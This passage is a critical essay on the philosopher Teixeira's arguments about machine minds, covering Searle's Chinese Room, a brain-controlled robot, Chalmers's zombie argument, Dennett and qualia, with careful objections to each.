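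To connect such a brain to a robot, doctors would insert millions of tiny electrodes through the femoral artery, in the thigh, while the donor was still alive. The electrodes would lodge in the brain's capillaries and detect the activity of individual neurons. After the donor's death, a supercomputer would decode the signals and use them to move the robot. Teixeira writes that we would then be building a robot for a human brain instead of building the robot's brain. He credits the electrode project to the Colombian neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás.

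He then applies Searle's principles to this machine. If understanding depends on the causal powers of a living brain, and this brain keeps those powers, the machine should understand. Teixeira concludes that if such a brain occupied the Chinese Room, Searle's argument would collapse even if consciousness depends on living matter. He adds that building the machine would answer Searle empirically as well as conceptually.

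He considers the objection that the mind is spread through the body, which this robot would lack. He replies with an argument from Dennett. If the mind were spread through the body, a surgeon reattaching a severed hand would have to anaesthetise the hand as well as the patient. But nobody feels pain in a severed hand.

The example refutes only the idea that each part of the body by itself has a share of the mind. A surgeon would not anaesthetise a sliver of brain in a dish either, and nobody concludes from this that brain tissue has nothing to do with the mind. Nasuto and colleagues discuss a stronger objection by Cosmelli and Thompson, who argue that consciousness depends on close interaction between the brain and a body that regulates itself. On their view, a body does more than supply sensations and carry out movements, and a robot's chassis cannot replace it. People paralysed from the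 neck down are conscious, but this does not refute the objection, because they still have hormones and a metabolism. Teixeira could reply that the equipment keeping the brain alive would do the regulating, but it would still be unclear how much of a body that equipment had to imitate.

### What Searle had already granted

If the brain in the robot were conscious, Searle could accept that. Teixeira attributes to him the view that only living brains, and never a machine made of inanimate parts, can produce consciousness, but Searle's position was less restrictive. In 1980 he allowed that an artificial nervous system could think, and in 1999 he wrote that we might one day build conscious artefacts from "nonbiological materials that duplicate, and not merely simulate" the brain's causal powers (quoted in Murphy 2015).

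Searle had also answered an objection very like Teixeira's. Critics at Berkeley had told him that engineers might eventually build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality requires, and that this would be artificial intelligence too. He replied only that this trivialized strong AI by redefining it as anything that produces cognition artificially.

The same reply works against Teixeira's robot, which would understand because it contained a human brain, not because it ran a program. The supercomputer would only translate signals for its limbs. Teixeira says that the machine would be borrowing its consciousness from a human being, in which case the robot's body is a prosthesis for the donor. Nasuto and Bishop, in *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, set aside hybrids of this kind because, when a sentient being is in control, any understanding comes from that being.

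Putting the brain in the Chinese Room would not help either, because the man in the room already has a brain. Searle pointed out that an English speaker is made of the right material for intentionality but still does not learn Chinese by memorising the program. A donated brain would understand the questions if the donor had known Chinese. Otherwise it would follow the rules without understanding Chinese, as the man does.

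One could avoid the donor by growing a culture from scratch and training it to answer in Chinese. Teixeira's article seems to have drawn no published replies, but Bishop and Nasuto, a member of Warwick's team, had considered this possibility about ten years earlier. They start from an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in a mouse's right motor cortex. The mouse kept turning left while the light was on and went back to exploring when it went off. Bishop and Nasuto imagine using light to make a mouse press levers in a sequence that spells out correct answers in Chinese. The mouse has a living brain and a complete body, but it would not understand the answers. They see no reason why a trained culture in a robot should understand them any better.

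The mouse is a convincing case of behaviour imposed by an experimenter, but a weaker model of learning, since children also learn their first language from stimulation they did not choose. Nasuto and Bishop argue that the forced movements do not arise from the animal's own needs. On this account, a hybrid that had its own needs and learned words in trying to meet them might come to understand, but running a program would again not be the reason.

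The empirical answer that Teixeira wants would also be hard to get, because Searle does not accept behaviour alone as proof of a mind. He said that we credit dogs and apes with intentionality because we cannot otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of material like ours. A robot that had a complete human brain and behaved like a person would satisfy both conditions. The Reading robot had the right sort of material, but a pulse, a spike and the researchers' software were enough to explain its turns.

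Teixeira's remaining argument supports conscious artefacts, but not strong AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument about recipes. If organisation is enough for a mind, one could be built from silicon without growing neurons. Yet in discussing cultured brains, Teixeira grants that Searle may be right that chips could not replace neurons without loss of consciousness.

Teixeira could still treat the two arguments as alternatives. Either organisation is enough for a mind, in which case a computer might have one, or the material matters, in which case we might make a mind out of suitable material. Both possibilities fit his closing claim that artificial intelligence is at least conceptually possible. But if the material matters, a computer made of the wrong material could run the right program and have no mind, so strong AI would be false, as Searle said. To refute Searle, Teixeira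 would have to show that organisation is enough.

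## Consciousness, zombies and qualia: his reading of Chalmers and Dennett

The Chinese Room is mainly about understanding. Whether a machine feels anything is a further question, and the answer might still be unclear even if the machine did everything a person does. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as how yellow looks or how a burn hurts. In his 1997 article on Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind*, Teixeira explains the book's theory and then raises his own objections.

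### The easy problems and the hard problem

People use the word "consciousness" for abilities such as being awake, paying attention, acting deliberately and reporting one's own mental states. Chalmers calls the problems of explaining these abilities the "easy problems", although they are difficult for the scientists who work on them. A scientist solves one by finding the mechanism that produces the ability. For example, to explain how I can tell you that I am hungry, a scientist only has to show how my brain retrieves information about its own state and makes it available for speech.

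The hard problem is explaining why brain processes come with experience. A complete account of how the brain distinguishes and reports colours would not explain why seeing yellow feels like anything. The Brazilian philosopher Gustavo Leal-Toledo (2006) points out that Chalmers is a functionalist about everything in the mind except consciousness.

Teixeira reviews the theories that Chalmers criticises on this ground. Francis Crick and Christof Koch linked consciousness to groups of neurons that oscillate in step, at 35 to 75 hertz, and so combine separate pieces of information about an object. Bernard Baars described a "global workspace", a noticeboard where specialised unconscious processors post information for all the others. Chalmers asks why oscillating in step, or being on the noticeboard, should feel like anything. He asks the same about Penrose's non-algorithmic processes and about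 quantum effects in the brain. The question is hard to answer, but one reason to be suspicious of it is that it applies so generally that no mechanism anyone could describe would satisfy Chalmers.

### The zombie argument

Chalmers's argument against materialism relies on supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. Two animals that match molecule for molecule must also match biologically. Teixeira adds that if the physical properties vary, the biological ones will vary too, which reverses the dependence. A cat can gain a few molecules of water without becoming any less alive. The error matters because functionalism requires that the same mental state can occur with different physical states.

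The dependence can be logical or merely natural. Borgoni (2011), in *A experiência consciente em David Chalmers*, explains the difference with Chalmers's image of God creating the world. If biology supervenes logically on physics, God had nothing more to do for living things once he had fixed the physical facts. If experience supervenes only naturally, God also had to add laws connecting brain states with experiences. Chalmers thinks experience supervenes only naturally, and he uses zombies to argue for this. A philosophical zombie is an imagined creature physically and functionally identical to a person but without experience. It winces and complains when it burns its hand but feels no pain.

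The argument runs as follows:

1. We can conceive, without contradiction, of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has experiences.
2. What we can conceive in this way is logically possible.
3. If such a world is logically possible, the physical facts do not logically guarantee experience.
4. If materialism is true, the physical facts guarantee all the others.
5. Therefore materialism is false.

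Critics mostly attack the first two steps. Against step 2, they say that someone ignorant of chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, even though it is impossible. Chalmers can answer that this person is imagining some other clear liquid, which could exist without hydrogen, and that we can't mistake something else for pain in this way, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

Chalmers concludes that experience is a basic feature of nature, like mass or space-time. Teixeira reports that Chalmers takes Maxwell as a precedent, who added charge and electromagnetic force to the list of fundamental things when nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism mechanically. Chalmers wants to add experience to the list, together with laws connecting it to physical processes. He calls this view naturalistic dualism because the new laws supplement those of physics without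 interfering with them.

### What the argument leaves open for machines

Teixeira extends the point to Cog, a humanoid robot that engineers at MIT were building in the 1990s. He says they aimed to build a machine that could do everything a human being does. Such a robot might duplicate all our functions and still have no experience. This is right as long as "might" means only that the idea contains no contradiction. He later writes, apparently on Chalmers's behalf, that Cog would be at most a zombie, but this does not follow. It is just as logically possible that my neighbour has no experience, but I don't conclude that she has none.

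The zombie argument therefore does not show that machines cannot be conscious. Chalmers thinks zombies are impossible in our world because its laws of nature connect experience with physical processes. One of the laws he proposes is the principle of organisational invariance, which states that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. By this principle, a silicon copy of a brain that preserved the causal pattern among the neurons would see yellow as the original did. Teixeira reports the principle and notes that Chalmers defends strong AI at the end of the book.

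Teixeira leaves out Chalmers's argument for the principle. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same work. If experience depended on the living material, it would fade or vanish during the operation, although the patient would go on saying that colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. Searle did not find this hard to believe, and had already imagined a patient who goes blind during such an operation while his mouth continues to describe what is in front of him. The argument makes the principle plausible to people who share Chalmers's reaction, but does not prove it.

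The principle also does not cover every robot that behaves like a person, because different internal organisations can produce the same behaviour. Somebody would have to compare a finished Cog's workings with a brain's before using the principle to draw any conclusion about the robot.

### Dennett and fame in the brain

Dennett rejects the hard problem. Teixeira presents Dennett's multiple drafts model as a crowd of small agents competing for attention. The agent that "shouts loudest" wins and directs what the system does next, and the corresponding mental state is conscious for that moment. No supervisor chooses the winner. Dennett once compared consciousness to fame, which everybody wants but each person has for only a few minutes before others take over.

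Two details of this account are misleading. Teixeira translates "drafts" as *camadas*, "layers", which loses Dennett's idea of a text that exists in several versions at once, none of them final. The image of a stage is also awkward, because Dennett denies that there is any place in the brain where everything comes together for an audience.

Chalmers objects that the model at most explains how we can report certain mental states, which is one of the easy problems. Someone could know which agent won and still ask why winning felt like anything. Dennett can reply by comparing consciousness to fame. If everyone recognises a singer and talks about her, it makes no sense to ask whether she is also famous. Likewise, he thinks, once we have explained a mental state's influence on memory, speech and action, there is no experience left over to explain. But the comparison only illustrates his view,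 and anyone who thinks that pain is more than its influence will deny that pain is like fame.

In the 1997 article Teixeira does not defend the model against Chalmers. His own objections nevertheless bring him close to Dennett.

### Teixeira's objections to Chalmers

Teixeira suspects that Chalmers has revived Descartes's dualism. He asks how far the idea that experience is a basic ingredient of the world is from Descartes's thinking substance. Chalmers says that information has a physical aspect and an experienced one, but Teixeira finds this as obscure as anything Descartes said about the soul. He places Chalmers beside Colin McGinn, who holds that human beings are not equipped to understand how matter produces experience. The complaint about obscurity is reasonable, since Chalmers does not make clear which information has an experienced aspect. The comparison with McGinn is less reasonable,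 because Chalmers proposes laws that researchers could try to make precise.

The comparison of zombies with Descartes's automata is also mistaken. Teixeira says that, for Descartes, a well-built automaton could do everything a person does and still lack a soul. But Descartes wrote in the *Discourse on the Method* that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, so his automaton would fail Turing's test, which a zombie would pass.

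Teixeira also objects to starting from one's own case. When we see a lobster writhing in hot water, he says, we attribute some experience to it without first consulting our own minds. That is true, but Chalmers is asking why the lobster feels anything, not how we come to believe that it does.

Teixeira then imagines that Cog has lived among us for a long time and everyone takes it for a human. One day it slips and cracks its skull on the bath, and we find wires and chips inside. He asks whether it would make sense to tell Cog that it never had any mental states. He calls this the problem of re-predication, and he clearly expects the answer to be no.

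The example shows that Cog's material alone is a poor reason to withdraw what we said about it. But if we found a radio receiver in the skull and learned that a technician in another building had chosen every word, we would have good reason to credit the thoughts to the technician instead. Behaviour is strong evidence, but we can lose confidence in it when we learn what produced it. The story is a weak objection to Chalmers, who would say that Cog was conscious if it had the right organisation.

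Teixeira also tries to show that the idea of a zombie is contradictory. Suppose the judge in a Turing test asks a zombie whether it has conscious experiences. If it answers yes or no, Teixeira says, it already presupposes the notion of conscious experience, even if it is lying. If it cannot answer, it fails the test, so it cannot do everything a person does, as a zombie is supposed to.

There is no contradiction here. One can answer questions about an experience without having it, as people blind from birth do when they talk competently about colours. Today's chatbots answer the judge's question fluently, and their replies depend partly on how companies have trained them. Teixeira would need to argue that nobody could have the concept of experience without having experiences. Chalmers could then say that the zombie lacks the full concept but produces the same sounds.

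His last objection compares consciousness with health. We cannot remove an organism's health while leaving all its organs and their interactions in perfect order, because health is a feature of the whole organism and not an additional part. He sees no reason why consciousness should be different.

Searle had made a similar comparison with liquidity, which Borgoni discusses together with Chalmers's reply. Given all the facts about how the molecules in a glass of water behave, it would be contradictory to deny that the water is liquid. Likewise, an organism whose organs all work properly together is healthy by definition. We have no such definition of experience in terms of how the parts work, and Chalmers and his opponents disagree about whether there could be one. So Teixeira's comparison shows what materialists believe about consciousness, but it gives Chalmers no reason to agree.

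### Could I be a zombie?

Teixeira returned to zombies in *Dualism and the Zombie Argument in 20th Century Philosophy of Mind* (2005), an article written with Leal-Toledo and based on Leal-Toledo's master's dissertation. Leal-Toledo (2009), in *O paradoxo de Chalmers*, sorts their criticisms into two groups. In one group, they argue that because we have no access to other people's qualia, we cannot imagine a being with qualia and then take them away. Chalmers can avoid this by starting with himself and imagining his own twin.

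The other criticism is more serious. My zombie twin's brain works exactly like mine, so the same physical process leads each of us to judge that he is conscious. His judgement is false, so how do I know that mine isn't? Leal-Toledo calls this "the problem of my mind", by analogy with the problem of whether other people have minds. He illustrates it with a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a drug that destroys the mind but leaves the body working normally. A man who took it unknowingly would notice nothing and carry on with his life. Leal-Toledo adds that the whole world might alternate between zombie and normal states without anyone finding out.

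Chalmers acknowledges the difficulty and calls it the paradox of phenomenal judgement. If physical causes explain everything in the physical world, they also explain why people judge that they are conscious. Experience then plays no part in explaining the judgement, yet we know that we have experiences. Chalmers answers that experience is its own evidence. I have this evidence and my zombie twin does not, even though we say the same things. He later added that an experience is part of the belief about it, a closer connection than cause and effect.

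Leal-Toledo replies that such evidence doesn't help if it cannot affect what I judge. He adds that if my experience of red is part of my belief about red, the two always change together, so I could never notice that today's red differs from yesterday's. He borrows this point from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined someone keeping a diary of a private sensation with no way to check that it was the same one each time.

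From this, Teixeira and Leal-Toledo infer that we cannot conceive of a difference between ourselves and zombies, so the argument for dualism undermines itself. This does not follow, since I can understand the difference between a real banknote and a perfect forgery without knowing which one is in my wallet. But they have found a real problem with Chalmers's theory. Experience was supposed to be what we know best, yet on his theory it makes no difference to anything we say about it, including the sentence "I am in pain".

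Dennett had treated this consequence as decisive in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He argued that if zombies were possible, consciousness would have no effects, which is absurd, so zombies are impossible. Leal-Toledo observes that Chalmers and Dennett both accept that link but draw opposite conclusions from it. Teixeira sides with Dennett. Borgoni agrees with the criticism and concludes that the zombie argument is not enough to refute materialism.

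### Qualia and brain scans

Teixeira sounded less like Dennett when Jorge interviewed him a few years later. He told her that brain imaging would continue to fail to capture qualia. If thinking of something yellow activates the same region in two people's brains, the scan cannot show whether one of them sees a more intense yellow. He called qualia a great challenge for science, whereas Dennett had argued that nothing has the special private properties philosophers attribute to qualia.

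Better scanners might reveal stronger activity in one brain than in the other. But to infer a more intense yellow, researchers would have to assume that activity and experience are related in the same way in both people, which the scan alone cannot establish. Chalmers's organisational principle could supply this assumption, but Teixeira did not mention this.

An example Teixeira gave in 2011, which Moraes (2018) repeats in *Teoria do ciborgue e o pós-humanismo*, is easier for materialists to answer. A person can close their eyes and imagine a yellow cow, but opening their skull would reveal only grey tissue. Materialists can reply that opening a phone does not reveal the photographs stored in it either.

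Teixeira also told Jorge that it would be hard ever to accept a theory of consciousness as final, mainly because scientists use the word differently. Some mean the mind in general and others mean self-consciousness, so "we do not know exactly what we are talking about". This is a good reason to distrust claims that somebody has solved the problem, but a weaker reason to expect the difficulty to last. Scientists often make their terms precise while developing a theory; for example, they measured temperature long before they could say what heat was.

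He returned to these topics in *A mente pós-evolutiva* ("The Post-Evolutionary Mind", 2010). Nöth, who reviewed the book, lists chapters on qualia, on philosophical zombies, and on mind, consciousness and life. On the jacket, Teixeira asked whether the mind-brain problem would remain unsolved in a world of androids and cyborgs.

### From one conscious device to a network

In *O pesadelo de Descartes* (2018), Teixeira wrote that researchers had until recently imagined artificial intelligence as a single powerful device that would develop a mind of its own and perhaps become conscious. They now expected intelligence spread over a network, which a few companies would supply like water or electricity and every internet user would help to build. He dated the change partly to a research partnership that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies announced in 2016.

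Much of this has happened. People now reach AI systems over the internet, and companies train them on text that millions of users wrote. But each system is still a particular trained model running on particular machines. The network makes it harder to ask whether an AI system is conscious, because one would have to specify whether the candidate was the model, one running copy of it or the whole service. Teixeira does not discuss this in the book's introduction, where he is more concerned with work and privacy.

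### Living with the problem

In *A Filosofia da Mente no Século XXI*, Teixeira (2020) gives up on finding a philosophical solution to the mind-brain problem. He says that artificial intelligence set out to build thinking machines and neuroscience to "photograph" consciousness, and that neither seems likely to succeed completely. He traces the problem to folk psychology, the everyday theory we use to explain one another's behaviour. This theory is full of contradictions. For example, we think of the mental as private and without effects, yet we also believe that worry gives people ulcers.

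Teixeira thinks people can go on using folk psychology, even though it is inconsistent, because it is useful. Eliminative materialists propose abandoning it. He compares it to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not make every statement provable. Cognitive science, he argues, should therefore study why and in what circumstances people raise the mind-brain problem, treating it as a kind of verbal behaviour. On this view, a philosopher who tries to solve the problem directly is like a psychiatrist who talks to a patient's demons instead of asking when the patient sees them. Teixeira recommends living more peacefully with the problem instead of continuing the "conceptual boxing" that philosophers have practised so far.

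This method is close to Dennett's, since it begins with what people say about their minds and looks for the causes. Teixeira also credits Dennett with the idea that computer simulation can discipline philosophers' imagination by making thought experiments testable. But the comparison with demons is hard to reconcile with Teixeira's statement in the same article that the mind-brain problem is not a pseudo-problem, as the psychiatrist ignores the demons because they don't exist. Chalmers would add that a zombie talks about consciousness just as we do and for the same physical reasons, so an explanation of the talk would apply equally to a creature that felt nothing.
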